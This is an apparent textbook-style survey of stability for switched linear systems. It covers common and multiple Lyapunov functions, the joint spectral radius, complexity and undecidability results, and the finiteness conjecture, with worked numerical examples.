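The lack of a common quadratic function does not prove that a pair is unstable. Dayawansa and Martin showed this in 1999 with two 2×2 modes that are stable under arbitrary switching but have no such function. Peet, in *LMI/SOS Tools for the Study of Hybrid Systems*, gives numbers for a pair of this kind:

A₁ = [−1 −1; 1 −1],  A₂ = [−1 −10; 0.1 −1].

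The product A₁A₂ = [0.9 11; −1.1 −9] has eigenvalues of about −0.53 and −7.57, so no quadratic function works.

To prove stability anyway, Dayawansa and Martin followed the worst trajectory. As Liberzon describes the argument, the velocities of the two modes are parallel on two lines through the origin. In each sector between these lines, one mode points further outward, and the worst trajectory always follows that mode. If this trajectory converges, so do all the others. For the pair above, the lines have slopes of about 1.18 and −0.084, and each half turn of the worst trajectory multiplies the distance from the origin by about 0.87.

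If the entries 10 and 0.1 become a and 1/a, with a at least 1, a common quadratic function exists up to a ≈ 5.83, but the system remains stable under arbitrary switching up to a ≈ 11.3. The mass has a similar gap. Its worst switching rule is the one described earlier, soft on the way out and stiff on the way back, and the motion under that rule dies out once the friction exceeds about 1.25. For friction between about 1.25 and 2, the mass is therefore stable under any switching, although it has no common quadratic function.

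### Converse theorems

Some common function always exists for a system that is stable under arbitrary switching. Mason, Chitour and Sigalotti (2022), in *On universal classes of Lyapunov functions for linear switched systems*, give an explicit formula:

V(x) = the largest possible value of ∫₀^∞ |x(t)| dt,

taken over all switching signals for a trajectory that starts at x. Uniform exponential stability makes V finite, with V(x) ≤ K|x|/κ. It also decreases along every trajectory. If the system runs under any signal from x to a later state x(s), that stretch followed by the worst continuation is one of the options that V(x) takes into account. Hence

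V(x) ≥ ∫₀ˢ |x(t)| dt + V(x(s)),

and V(x(s)) is smaller than V(x). For linear modes, uniformity is not even an extra assumption. Liberzon credits Angeli with showing that if every trajectory under every signal tends to zero, the convergence is automatically exponential and uniform.

This V is of little use for testing stability, since computing it requires knowing all the trajectories. But other theorems guarantee functions with simpler forms. According to Shorten and colleagues, a stable switched linear system always has a common Lyapunov function made of finitely many quadratic pieces, one made of finitely many linear pieces, and one that is a sum of even powers of linear functions.

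Peet's lecture includes a case where two quadratic pieces are enough. The modes are

A₁ = [−100 0; 0 −1],  A₂ = [8 −9; 120 −18],

and V is the larger of 14x₁² − 2x₁x₂ + x₂² and x₂². Neither piece could do this alone. Mode 1 increases the first piece where x₂ is between about 17 and 84 times x₁, but there the second piece is the larger one, and mode 1 decreases it. Mode 2 can increase the second piece, though only where the first is larger.

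### How complicated the function may have to be

Nobody can say in advance how many pieces, or what polynomial degree, a common Lyapunov function will need. Mason, Boscain and Chitour (2004), in *Common Polynomial Lyapunov Functions for Linear Switched Systems*, prove that every stable switched linear system has a common polynomial Lyapunov function, but that no single degree works for all systems, even among those with two modes and two state variables.

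The proof considers stable pairs that approach a pair on the boundary of stability, whose worst trajectory is a closed curve. If polynomials of some fixed degree served as common Lyapunov functions for all the stable pairs, suitably scaled versions would converge to a polynomial that is constant along the closed curve. The curve consists of arcs of spirals from the two modes. A polynomial that is constant on an arc of a spiral is constant along the whole spiral, which converges to the origin, where the polynomial is zero. The limit would then be zero everywhere, which the scaling rules out.

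The 2022 paper extends this to functions made of a bounded number of polynomial pieces and measures how the required degree grows. Its example is the pair with parameter a above, with a decay rate of 0.1 instead of 1. This pair is stable under arbitrary switching up to a ≈ 1.367. Quadratic functions prove stability up to 1.22, polynomials of degree 4 up to 1.325, degree 16 up to 1.36 and degree 32 up to 1.3647. A modest degree is therefore enough for most of the range, and the required degree rises steeply only near the boundary.

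In *Lower Bounds on Complexity of Lyapunov Functions for Switched Linear Systems*, Ahmadi and Jungers (2015) obtain similar results in discrete time. In one of their examples, mode 2 rotates the state by 90/k degrees and shrinks it slightly. Mode 1 keeps only the first component, amplifies it and moves it to the second axis. The most dangerous sequence is k rotations followed by one use of mode 1, so it gets longer as k grows. For k = 7, the system is stable under arbitrary switching, but no polynomial Lyapunov function of degree below 24 can prove it. Ahmadi and Jungers also show that no computable function of the matrix entries gives a degree that is always sufficient.

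Finding a common Lyapunov function proves that the system is stable under any switching, but a search that fails up to some degree does not show whether the system is stable. Ahmadi and Jungers are fairly optimistic despite this limitation, because different types of function tend to fail on different systems and a designer can try several.

### Small errors in the matrices

Small errors in the matrices can break the algebraic conditions, which matters for real controllers because their closed-loop matrices come from measured masses, friction coefficients and gains. Changing one entry by a millionth is usually enough to stop two matrices from commuting. Agrachev and Liberzon prove that arbitrarily close to any pair of matrices there is another pair that generates the Lie algebra of all matrices of that size. In two or more dimensions, such a pair fails every condition of this type.

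A sufficiently small error does not destroy stability, but the algebraic conditions do not specify how small it must be, and even nearly identical matrices can be unstable under switching. In *On the Dynamic Instability of a Class of Switching System*, Shorten, Ó Cairbre and Curran (2000) construct pairs of matrices that have the same eigenvalues and almost the same eigenvectors but can be destabilized by switching. For a numerical example in this style, let both modes have eigenvalues −1000 and −1. Mode 1 has its eigenvectors along the axes, and mode 2 has them along (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1), less than 6 degrees away. This tilt is the only difference between the modes, yet their equal average has an eigenvalue of about +1.5, so fast switching between them diverges.

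The matrix inequalities give a margin for error in the matrices Aᵢ. If the largest eigenvalue of AᵢᵀP + PAᵢ is at most −q in every mode, then V = xᵀPx remains a common function when each Aᵢ has an error E whose norm (the largest factor by which E can stretch a vector) is below q/(2p_max). The error may vary with time, because the inequality applies at each instant. For the untilted mode with P = I, the margin is 1. The tilt is a small angle, but it changes some entries by about 100, far outside the margin. For the mass with friction 3, the function 6y² + 3yv + v² tolerates any error up to about 0.066 in either matrix. If the friction or stiffness is less certain than that, a designer can include the extreme values as additional modes and use the solver to look for one P that works for all of them.

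## The joint spectral radius and the difficulty of deciding stability

When a search for a common Lyapunov function fails, the designer still does not know whether switching can destabilize the system. For digital controllers, the answer depends on the *joint spectral radius* ρ of the system's matrices, which is the largest long-run growth rate per step over all products of those matrices. The system x(k+1) = A_σ(k) x(k) is stable under arbitrary switching exactly when ρ is below 1, but ρ is difficult to compute.

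### Definition and link to stability

The norm ‖M‖ of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Among all products of k matrices from the set, take the largest norm, and then take its k-th root to get a growth rate per step. The joint spectral radius is the limit

ρ = lim_(k→∞) max ‖A_σ(k) ⋯ A_σ(2) A_σ(1)‖^(1/k),

where the maximum runs over all sequences of k modes. Rota and Strang introduced it in 1960. For a single matrix, it equals the *spectral radius*, the largest magnitude of an eigenvalue.

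If ρ < 1, there is a number r between ρ and 1, and for some length k every product of k matrices has norm at most rᵏ. A product of N matrices splits into blocks of k with at most k − 1 matrices left over, so its norm is at most a constant times rᴺ. Since r < 1 and the constant is the same for every switching signal, the system is uniformly exponentially stable. Conversely, if |x(k)| ≤ K e^(−κk)|x(0)| under every signal, then every product of k matrices has norm at most K e^(−κk). The k-th root of this bound tends to e^(−κ), so ρ is below 1.

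Every length k also gives a lower and an upper bound:

(largest spectral radius of a product of k matrices)^(1/k) ≤ ρ ≤ (largest norm of such a product)^(1/k).

The lower bound holds because a switching signal can repeat one product forever, and the upper bound holds because long products split into shorter blocks. The two bounds can be made arbitrarily close by using long enough products.

Take, for example,

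C₁ = [0 2; 0 0],  C₂ = [0 0; 2 0].

Mode C₁ moves twice the second component into first place and discards the first component. Mode C₂ moves twice the first component into second place and discards the second. Since C₁² = C₂² = 0, either mode alone brings every state to zero in two steps. Both matrices have norm 2, so ρ is at most 2. The two-step product C₁C₂ = [4 0; 0 0] has eigenvalue 4, so ρ is at least √4 = 2, and therefore ρ = 2. Starting from (1, 0) and alternating the modes, with C₂ first, gives (0, 2), (4, 0), (0, 8) and so on.

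If we replace the 2 in both matrices with a positive number c, then ρ = c, and every weighted average of the two matrices has spectral radius at most c/2. So when c is between 1 and 2, all the averages are stable, but alternating between the two matrices still causes divergence.

The running pair also has a joint spectral radius if we let it switch only at fixed sampling times. With a sampling interval of 0.0497 seconds, the time of a quarter turn, the two matrices are approximately

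[0 0.30; −3.01 0] and [0 3.01; −0.30 0].

Both have norm 3.01, and their product has the eigenvalue −9.05 found earlier, so ρ is about 3.01.

### Why no fast algorithm is likely

The bounds meet after two steps in these examples, but in general they may need long products, and m modes have mᵏ products of length k. Tsitsiklis and Blondel (1997), in *The Lyapunov Exponent and Joint Spectral Radius of Pairs of Matrices*, prove that unless P = NP, no algorithm can approximate ρ for every pair of matrices and every error tolerance in time polynomial in the number of digits needed to write down the matrices and the tolerance. P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in time polynomial in the length of the input, and NP is the class for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Whether P = NP was still an open question in early December 2026.

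The proof turns a logic problem into a pair of matrices. The satisfiability problem asks whether some assignment of true or false to n variables satisfies all of q clauses, such as "x₁ is true or x₃ is false". Tsitsiklis and Blondel construct two matrices of zeros and ones that move tokens around a graph in rounds of n + 2 steps:

- In the first step, each token at the start node becomes q tokens, one for each clause.
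- In each of the next n steps, the choice of matrix sets one variable to true or false. A token moves to a safe track once a choice satisfies its clause.
- In the last step, tokens on the safe track return to the start node and the others disappear.

One round therefore multiplies the number of tokens at the start node by the number of satisfied clauses. If some assignment satisfies every clause, ρ is at least q^(1/(n+2)). Otherwise it is at most (q − 1)^(1/(n+2)). Computing ρ accurately enough would therefore solve the satisfiability problem. With 100 variables and 400 clauses, the two values differ by only about 0.0025 percent, so a rough estimate of ρ would not distinguish the two cases.

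By the same reduction, it is NP-hard to decide whether two given matrices are stable under arbitrary switching.

### Deciding whether ρ is at most 1

An NP-hard problem may still be solvable given enough time, but a problem is *undecidable* if no algorithm gives the right answer on every input, however long it runs. In *The boundedness of all products of a pair of matrices is undecidable*, Blondel and Tsitsiklis (2000) prove that it is undecidable whether ρ is at most 1 for sets of matrices with rational entries, even for sets of only two matrices.

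Their proof starts from a *probabilistic automaton*, a machine with finitely many states that reads a word letter by letter and moves between states at random. Each letter has a matrix of transition probabilities, whose rows each sum to 1. Some states count as accepting. For a threshold λ between 0 and 1, no algorithm can decide for every automaton whether some word leads to an accepting state with probability above λ.

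Blondel and Tsitsiklis add one more matrix that restarts the automaton. It discards the probability outside the accepting states, divides the rest by λ and returns it to the starting distribution. Suppose λ is 0.5 and some word reaches an accepting state with probability 0.6. Reading this word and then restarting multiplies the total by 1.2, so repeating these steps makes the product grow without bound, and ρ is above 1. If no word reaches an accepting state with probability above λ, restarting after a word never increases the total, so all products stay bounded and ρ is at most 1. An algorithm that decided whether ρ ≤ 1 would therefore also decide the automaton question, which is undecidable.

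This construction has one matrix for each letter and one for the restart. To reduce these to two, Blondel and Tsitsiklis place them as blocks along the diagonal of one large matrix and use a second matrix to shift the state from block to block. A switching signal with suitably timed shifts can apply the original matrices in any order.

The result extends to a simple kind of state-driven switching, in which one mode acts when a fixed combination of the state variables is non-negative and the other acts when it is negative. Blondel and Tsitsiklis add two state variables whose starting values encode a sequence of modes, much like binary digits, and every finite sequence can occur. It is therefore undecidable whether all trajectories of such a system stay bounded.

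### The open question about ρ below 1

Stability under arbitrary switching requires ρ < 1, and the theorem does not settle whether this condition is decidable. Every set of matrices in the construction has ρ ≥ 1, because it includes a matrix whose rows sum to 1, and such a matrix has the eigenvalue 1. The construction therefore distinguishes only ρ = 1 from ρ > 1, and the system is not stable in either case.

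We can test for stability by computing the lower and upper bounds for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. If ρ is below 1, the upper bound eventually drops below 1, which proves stability. If ρ is above 1, the lower bound eventually rises above 1, and the product that achieves this gives a periodic signal under which the system diverges. The procedure may run forever only when ρ is exactly 1.

Blondel and Nesterov (2005), in *Computationally efficient approximations of the joint spectral radius*, describe the decidability of "ρ < 1" as unknown, and it appears to be open still. *Iterative graph lifting for automatic design of path-complete stability certificates* (2026), from July, cites only the theorem about ρ ≤ 1. Several proofs from later in 2026 concern related problems:

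- Shevchenko, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, treat a single system whose velocity is a polynomial of the state with all terms of the same degree. For every odd degree from 3 up, and enough state variables, stability is undecidable.
- *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable* (2026) covers model predictive control, in which the controller solves a new optimization problem at every step.
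- *Mortality Is Undecidable for 2 × 2 Integer Matrices* (2026) is about whether some product of given matrices is zero, which would mean that some switching signal brings every state exactly to rest. This depends on the most favorable signal, whereas ρ depends on the least favorable one.

### Whether testing periodic signals is enough

The two-bound procedure would always stop if every set of matrices had a finite product that attains ρ. When ρ is 1, the lower bound would then reach 1 at some length and show that the system is not stable. In 1995, Lagarias and Wang conjectured that such a product always exists, which became known as the *finiteness conjecture*. Equivalently, they conjectured that a system whose trajectories converge to zero under every periodic signal is stable under all signals.

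Bousch and Mairesse refuted the conjecture in 2002. Blondel, Theys and Vladimirov, in *Switched systems that are periodically stable may be unstable*, outline a more elementary proof with the pair

D₁ = [1 1; 0 1],  D₂ = α[1 0; 1 1],

where α is between 0 and 1. For α = 1, alternating between the two is optimal, and ρ is the golden ratio, about 1.618. As α gets smaller, D₂ contributes less growth, and the best pattern uses it less often. For each finite pattern, the values of α at which it is optimal form a closed interval, and the intervals of essentially different patterns do not overlap. There are only countably many finite patterns, and apart from a trivial case, countably many disjoint closed intervals cannot fill the range from 0 to 1. So for some values of α, no finite pattern is optimal.

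The first explicit value, about 0.7493, comes from Hare, Morris and colleagues (2010), in *An explicit counterexample to the Lagarias-Wang finiteness conjecture*. At this α, repeating some short patterns gives the following growth:

| Repeated product | Growth per step |
|---|---|
| D₁D₂ | 1.400629 |
| D₁D₁D₂ | 1.408876 |
| D₁D₁D₂D₁D₂ | 1.409245 |
| D₁D₁D₂D₁D₁D₂D₁D₂ | 1.409247 |

Longer patterns increase the growth rate by ever smaller amounts, and none attains ρ. If we divide both matrices by ρ, every periodic signal brings the state to zero, but some nonperiodic signal does not.

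Such exceptions occur only at ρ = 1, since for ρ > 1 some periodic signal always diverges. They may also require irrational entries. In *On the Finiteness Property for Rational Matrices*, Jungers and Blondel prove that if the conjecture holds for pairs of matrices made of zeros and ones, it holds for all finite sets of non-negative rational matrices. If the conjecture held for all rational matrices, an algorithm could decide whether ρ < 1 for them.

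Even so, a tester would not know when to stop, because Blondel and Tsitsiklis show that no algorithm can compute, for every set of rational matrices, a length at which some product is certain to attain ρ. The critical pattern can be long even in simple systems. In the example from Ahmadi and Jungers described earlier, the most dangerous sequence is k rotations by mode 2 followed by one amplification by mode 1. Suppose k is 30, so each rotation is 3 degrees, and mode 2 shrinks the state by a factor of 0.9999 while mode 1 amplifies it by 1.004. Thirty rotations followed by mode 1 then multiply the distance from the origin by about 1.001, so the system diverges if the pattern repeats. With any other number of rotations, the factor is below 1. The roughly two billion repeating patterns with periods of up to 30 steps therefore all converge, and the shortest one that diverges has 31 steps.

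### Two copies at an irrational ratio of speeds

Shorten and colleagues asked the same question about periodic signals in continuous time. Here the answer depends on the number of state variables.

For two state variables, checking periodic signals and constant mixtures of the modes is enough to decide stability. To explain why, Bochi and Morris (2026), in *A Poincaré-Bendixson theorem for Bebutov shifts and applications to switched systems*, adjust the damping until the system is exactly on the boundary of stability. For the cases that matter, one can then measure distance from the origin so that no trajectory ever moves outward and, from every state, some trajectory stays at a constant distance. With two state variables, the states at a given distance form a closed curve. If a trajectory that stays on this curve returns to its starting point, repeating the same switches gives a periodic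 signal under which the state never decays. Otherwise the trajectory converges to a point on the curve, where some average of the modes has zero velocity.

With three state variables, the trajectory moves on a surface shaped like a sphere. By the classical Poincaré–Bendixson theorem, the states that a trajectory of a smooth flow on a sphere keeps approaching include either a rest point or a closed orbit. Bochi and Morris extend the theorem to switched systems, so the answer for three variables is again yes. Pyatnitskiy and Rapoport had announced this result without a detailed proof.

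With four state variables the answer is no. Morris starts from a pair of modes with two state variables, on the boundary of stability. To three decimals, his numerical example is

E₀ = [−1 −0.222; 1.706 −0.130],  E₁ = [−0.130 −1.706; 0.222 −1].

As in the running example, the worst signal switches at the axes. Mode E₀ acts where the two components have the same sign and E₁ where they have opposite signs. Each quarter turn takes 1.81 seconds, but here the damping exactly cancels the growth, so the state ends as far from the origin as it started. The signal repeats every 3.61 seconds, and the state circulates forever. Under any periodic signal other than this one and its time shifts, the state decays to zero exponentially.

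Morris then combines two copies of this system, with states x and y, and makes the second run √2 times as fast. The state variables of the combined system are the four products x₁y₁, x₁y₂, x₂y₁ and x₂y₂, which obey linear equations by the product rule. Each copy has two modes, so the combined system has four, each with a 4×4 matrix. The distance of the combined state from the origin is |x| times |y|, so it stays away from zero only if neither copy decays.

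The first copy avoids decay only if its switching repeats every 3.61 seconds, and the faster copy only if its switching repeats every 2.55 seconds. To keep both copies from decaying, a periodic signal would need a period that is a whole multiple of both times. No such period exists, because the ratio of the two times is √2, which is irrational. Under every periodic signal, therefore, at least one copy decays while the other stays bounded, and the combined state goes to zero. A nonperiodic signal can switch each copy at its own times, so that neither copy decays and the combined state does not go to zero.

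Every state is a sum of states of this product form, so every state converges under periodic signals. Since the system is on the boundary of stability, slightly more damping in all four modes would make it stable under every signal. Morris leaves open whether a system with only two or three modes can behave this way.

### Bounds and certificates that computers can find

Simulating many switching patterns does not generally prove that a system is stable, because a destabilizing pattern may be longer than any that was tried or may never repeat. A certificate of stability may still be easy to find for a given system, since the hardness theorems only rule out a method that works quickly, or at all, on every system.

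The simplest certificate is again a common quadratic function. If a positive definite matrix P and a number γ satisfy

xᵀAᵢᵀPAᵢx ≤ γ² xᵀPx

for every state x and every mode i, then √(xᵀPx) grows by at most the factor γ in each step, and ρ is at most γ. A solver can find the smallest such γ to any desired accuracy. Blondel and Nesterov prove that this γ is at most √m times ρ, where m is the number of modes. An earlier result gives √n in place of √m, where n is the number of state variables. For two modes, the quadratic bound is therefore too high by a factor of at most √2 ≈ 1.41, no matter how many state variables there are. Every pair with ρ below 0.707 has a common quadratic Lyapunov function, and if the smallest γ comes out at √2 or more, the pair is certainly not stable under arbitrary switching.

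The proof uses the operation that takes a symmetric matrix X to the sum of AᵢXAᵢᵀ over all m modes. Applying it k times produces mᵏ terms, each growing at a rate of at most ρ² per application, so the sum grows at a rate of at most mρ². If X has no negative eigenvalues, neither does any of the terms, so a bound on the sum also bounds each term. This gives a common quadratic function with γ arbitrarily close to √m ρ.

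The factor √2 can actually occur. Let

F₁ = a[1 0; 1 0],  F₂ = a[0 1; 0 −1],

with a positive. Both matrices have spectral radius a, so ρ is at least a. Applying the inequality for F₁ to the state (1, 0) and the inequality for F₂ to (0, 1), and adding the two, gives 2a² ≤ γ². The quadratic bound is therefore at least √2a, and it proves stability only when a is below 0.707.

Using more than one function removes the gap. Let V₁ = x₁² and V₂ = x₂². The function used at each step is the one with the same number as the mode about to act. Mode F₁ takes the state to (ax₁, ax₁), where both functions equal a² times the old value of V₁. Mode F₂ takes it to (ax₂, −ax₂), where both equal a² times the old value of V₂. The value is therefore multiplied by a² at each step, whatever the next mode is. So ρ = a, and the pair is stable under arbitrary switching for every a below 1.

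This is a small case of a *path-complete* certificate, which uses a graph with a Lyapunov function at each node and a mode on each arrow. Each arrow requires that, after one step in its mode, the function at its head be smaller than the function at its tail was before the step. The graph is path-complete if every finite sequence of modes appears along some path, and the inequalities then cover every switching signal. Larger graphs can prove stability in more cases, but they require the solver to find more functions. *Iterative graph lifting for automatic design of path-complete stability certificates* aims to automate the choice of graph.

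Polynomials of higher degree also tighten the bound. A polynomial V of degree 2d and the differences γ^(2d)V(x) − V(Aᵢx) must be sums of squares of polynomials, which a convex solver can check. The error bound follows from the quadratic case because the list of all products of d state variables also evolves linearly, and a quadratic function of that list is a polynomial of degree 2d in the state. For two modes, the guaranteed factor falls from 1.41 at degree 2 to 1.19 at degree 4 and 1.09 at degree 8.

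Blondel and Nesterov also give a method with the same guaranteed factors that needs only the largest eigenvalue of a single matrix. For two modes with ten state variables, that matrix has 55 rows for the factor 1.41, 1,540 rows for 1.19 and about 1.2 million rows for 1.09. For any fixed tolerance, the running time is polynomial in the number of state variables. The exponent grows as the tolerance shrinks, so the method does not conflict with the NP-hardness theorem.

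For systems with two state variables, *Stability and Bifurcations of Planar Switched Linear and Homogeneous Systems* (Shevchenko and Liu, 2026) gives explicit necessary and sufficient conditions for stability under arbitrary switching.

In discrete time, ρ can often be found exactly. The *invariant polytope algorithm* starts from a product that seems to grow fastest and scales the matrices so that its growth rate is 1. It then follows the product's leading eigenvector under all the modes and builds a polytope from the points it reaches. If no mode takes any corner outside the polytope, then no product grows faster than the chosen one. For C₁ and C₂ divided by 2, the algorithm finishes almost at once with the corners (±1, 0) and (0, ±1), because each mode takes every corner to another corner or to zero. *The finiteness conjecture for 3 × 3 binary matrices* (Mejstrik, 2022) reports that the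 algorithm finds the exact value for most families of matrices. The algorithm can succeed only if some finite product attains ρ. Experiments in *Partial classification of spectrum maximizing products for pairs of 2×2 matrices* (Laskawiec, 2024) suggest that typical sets of matrices have such a product and that it is often a simple one.

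## Multiple Lyapunov functions for restricted switching

The running pair has no common Lyapunov function, but it may still be stable under the signals that a particular decision module generates. To prove that it is stable, we can use the method of *multiple Lyapunov functions*, which gives each mode i its own Lyapunov function Vᵢ and constrains the values of these functions at the switching times.

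### Branicky's condition

A switched system can diverge even when each Vᵢ decreases in its own mode. For example, let V₁ = 10x₁² + x₂² and use the rule that makes the running pair diverge by switching at every axis. V₁ is 10 when mode 1 switches on at (1, 0), and it falls to 9.05 over the next quarter turn. Mode 2 then raises V₁ to 820 before mode 1 switches on again.

Branicky's thesis adds a condition on the times when a mode switches on. For every mode i,

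- Vᵢ never increases while mode i is active, and
- at every switch-on of mode i, Vᵢ is no higher than at the previous switch-on of mode i.

While other modes act, Vᵢ may rise and fall freely. If a system with finitely many modes satisfies this condition along every trajectory, trajectories that start close enough to the origin stay as close to it as we like. For the state also to converge to the origin, Vᵢ must drop by a definite amount from each switch-on of mode i to the next. Lin and Antsaklis require a drop of at least ρ|x|², where ρ is a positive constant and x is the state at the earlier switch-on. They also allow comparing the values of Vᵢ when mode i switches off instead.

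The proof shows why temporary growth cannot compound. For the running pair, let V₂ = x₁² + 10x₂², so that both functions lie between |x|² and 10|x|². Suppose the system starts in mode 1 at distance 1 from the origin. V₁ is at most 10, so the distance stays below √10 until the first switch. V₂ is then at most 10 × 10 = 100, so the distance stays below 10 while mode 2 acts. When mode 1 switches on again, V₁ is still at most 10, and when mode 2 next switches on, V₂ is still at most 100. These limits hold for any number of switches. A third mode could add another factor of √10, and Branicky points out that the theorem fails for infinitely many modes.

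An earlier version of the condition, in Branicky's *Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems* (1993), compares Vᵢ when mode i switches on with its value when mode i last switched off. This is stricter because Vᵢ has already fallen by the time mode i switches off.

### When the active value never jumps up

A stricter condition, which is easier to check, requires the new mode's function to be no larger than the old mode's at each switch. The *active value*, which is the value of Vᵢ for the active mode i, then never jumps up. Since it also falls between switches, it decreases all the time, much as a common Lyapunov function would.

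Suppose the running pair switches only on the vertical axis, where x₁ = 0. Divide V₂ by 10, which does not affect whether it decreases, and use

V₁ = 10x₁² + x₂²,  V₂ = x₁²/10 + x₂².

On the vertical axis both equal x₂², so the active value does not jump at all. In its own mode, each function satisfies V' = −2V exactly. The active value therefore decays as e^(−2t), and

|x(t)| ≤ 10 e^(−t) |x(0)|

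for every signal that switches only on this axis. The factor of 10 is hardly an exaggeration. A state that starts at (1, 0) in mode 1 and changes to mode 2 on the vertical axis reaches a distance of 9.05 half a turn later. But it cannot change back to mode 1 there, and the next quarter turn in mode 2 brings it closer again.

The same proof works for any other line through the origin, because we can rescale V₂ so that the two functions agree on that line. No single scaling makes them agree on both axes. With the scaling above, a switch from mode 2 to mode 1 on the horizontal axis multiplies the value of the active function by 100. The destabilizing rule makes this switch once every half turn, during which the active value decays by only 18 percent.

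Branicky's condition permits such jumps if the modes run long enough between them. If each mode runs for a quarter turn plus six full revolutions, about 1.24 seconds, the active value still jumps a hundredfold at every second switch. But V₁ and V₂ are each about 30 percent lower each time their own mode switches on than the time before, so the system converges. The size of the jump can thus be used to set a limit on how often a system may switch.

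### Piecewise quadratic functions

When the state alone determines the active mode, each Lyapunov function needs to be positive and decreasing only in the region where its mode is active. A *piecewise quadratic Lyapunov function* equals xᵀPᵢx in the region Ωᵢ of mode i, and its value must not jump up when the state crosses into another region.

When the running pair uses mode 1 to the left of the vertical axis and mode 2 to the right, the set where this function is at most 1 is half of one ellipse joined to half of another. It extends 0.32 to the left of the axis and 3.16 to the right. Trajectories that start in this set never leave it, although they can leave either of the full ellipses. The course notes *Stability via multiple Lyapunov functions* plot the two ellipses for a milder pair with the same switching line, and a solver confirms that the milder pair has no common quadratic Lyapunov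 function.

Convex solvers can search for the matrices Pᵢ. Suppose Ωᵢ is the set of states with xᵀQᵢx ≥ 0 for a known symmetric matrix Qᵢ. The solver looks for Pᵢ and a number θᵢ ≥ 0 such that

AᵢᵀPᵢ + PᵢAᵢ + θᵢQᵢ is negative definite.

Inside Ωᵢ the term θᵢxᵀQᵢx is nonnegative, so xᵀ(AᵢᵀPᵢ + PᵢAᵢ)x must be negative and the function decreases. Outside Ωᵢ the function may increase. Adding such a term is called the *S-procedure*. According to the course notes, it misses no solutions when a single quadratic inequality describes the region and some state satisfies it strictly, but it can miss some when there are several inequalities. Similar terms relax the positivity condition on Pᵢ so that it applies only where needed. If two regions meet along a line with direction f, their functions agree on it when fᵀ(Pᵢ − Pⱼ)f = 0, which is also linear in the unknown entries of Pᵢ and Pⱼ.

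Sometimes a single matrix P is enough. Take the rule under which the running pair converges quickly, with mode 1 in quadrants 1 and 3 and mode 2 in quadrants 2 and 4. Mode 1 then acts where x₁x₂ ≥ 0, which corresponds to Q₁ = [0 1; 1 0]. With P = I and θ₁ = 90,

A₁ᵀ + A₁ + 90Q₁ = [−2 −90; −90 −2] + [0 90; 90 0] = [−2 0; 0 −2].

So |x|² decreases wherever mode 1 acts, and by symmetry wherever mode 2 acts.

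The method also works when the modes are unstable. Lin and Antsaklis give an example with the matrices

[0 10; 0 0] and [1.5 2; −2 −0.5].

Under the first, x₁ can grow without limit, and under the second every nonzero state spirals outward. The first mode acts where x₁/x₂ is between −4 and 2, and the second acts elsewhere. The solver finds

P₁ = [0.1 −0.45; −0.45 41.12],  P₂ = [4.38 3.83; 3.83 6.88].

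The two functions are equal on both boundary lines. For example, both are 39.7x₂² on x₁ = 2x₂. Each decreases in its own region, so the system is stable. The guaranteed decay rate is only 0.012 per second. The true rate is about 0.15 per second, since each half turn takes 0.93 seconds and multiplies the distance from the origin by 0.87.

As with common Lyapunov functions, a failed search does not prove instability. If the solver must also choose the regions, the unknown Qᵢ multiply the unknown θᵢ, so the problem is no longer convex. Lin and Antsaklis note that problems of this kind are NP-hard.

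### Converse theorems

For some restricted classes of signals, researchers have proved that suitable functions always exist. Liu, Della Rossa and Tanwani, in *Converse Lyapunov Theorem for Switched Nonlinear Systems with Constrained Switching Signals*, allow some of the modes to be unstable. Over any stretch of time, they compute

T = d × (number of switches) + c × (time spent in possibly unstable modes) − (elapsed time),

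with fixed weights d > 0 and c > 1. For linear modes, they study the bound

|x(t)| ≤ M e^(T − φt) |x(0)|

with constants M > 1 and φ > 0. If T never exceeds some limit, this bound makes the state decay exponentially.

They prove that the bound holds for all signals with limited T exactly when each mode i has a function Vᵢ that grows at a rate below c − 1 if the mode may be unstable and falls at a rate above 1 otherwise, and the active value grows by at most a factor of e^d at each switch. Multiplying these factors along a trajectory shows that such functions imply the bound. For the converse, they define Vᵢ(x) as the largest future distance from the origin, suitably discounted, over all signals that start in mode i at x. Like the similar formula for a common Lyapunov function, this definition does not help a designer compute Vᵢ.

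The theorem characterizes this bound, which is stronger than stability. A system can be uniformly stable for each limit on T and still violate the bound, because the constants in its stability estimate may depend on the limit. Liu and colleagues also review earlier converse theorems for signals with lower and upper limits on the time between switches.

### Switching rules that imply the condition

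Branicky's condition depends on the Lyapunov functions' values along trajectories, so checking it directly requires solving the equations. This is the method's weakness, since people use Lyapunov functions to avoid solving them. The designer therefore has to either choose a switching rule that implies the condition or enforce the condition while the system runs.

Koutsoukos and Antsaklis take the first approach in *Design of Stabilizing Switching Control Laws for Discrete and Continuous-Time Linear Systems*. They start with stable modes, each with a piecewise linear Lyapunov function. For every pair of modes, they compute the states at which the new mode's function is no larger than the old one's. These states form cones, because both functions scale with the state. If every switch happens inside the cone for its pair of modes, the value of the active Lyapunov function never increases at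 a switch, whatever the timing of the switches.

We can do the same for the running pair with V₁ = 10x₁² + x₂² and V₂ = x₁² + 10x₂². Here V₁ ≤ V₂ exactly where |x₁| ≤ |x₂|, so the rule allows a switch to mode 1 only where |x₁| ≤ |x₂| and to mode 2 only where |x₁| ≥ |x₂|. Under every switching signal that obeys this rule, |x(t)| ≤ √10 e^(−t)|x(0)|.

These cones allow for some delay, unlike a rule that requires switching exactly on a line. A digital controller detects that the state has crossed a line only at its next sample, so Lin and Antsaklis warn that switches in discrete time occur in a band around the line. Suppose the running pair uses mode 1 on one side of the vertical axis and mode 2 on the other, but each switch comes 3 milliseconds late. The distance from the origin then grows by about 14 percent per revolution, although the rule is provably stable without the delay. If the system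 instead switches to mode 1 at the vertical axis and to mode 2 at the horizontal axis, each switch can be up to 9.7 milliseconds late and still occur inside the correct cone.

### Enforcing the condition at run time

A decision module can also enforce Branicky's condition directly. For each mode i, it stores the value of Vᵢ from when that mode was last switched on. On a request to switch to mode i, the module computes Vᵢ at the current state and blocks the switch unless this value is lower than the stored one by at least a fixed percentage.

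But the module must never block a takeover needed for safety. If it did, the task policy would stay in control and could violate a constraint before the stability condition was met.

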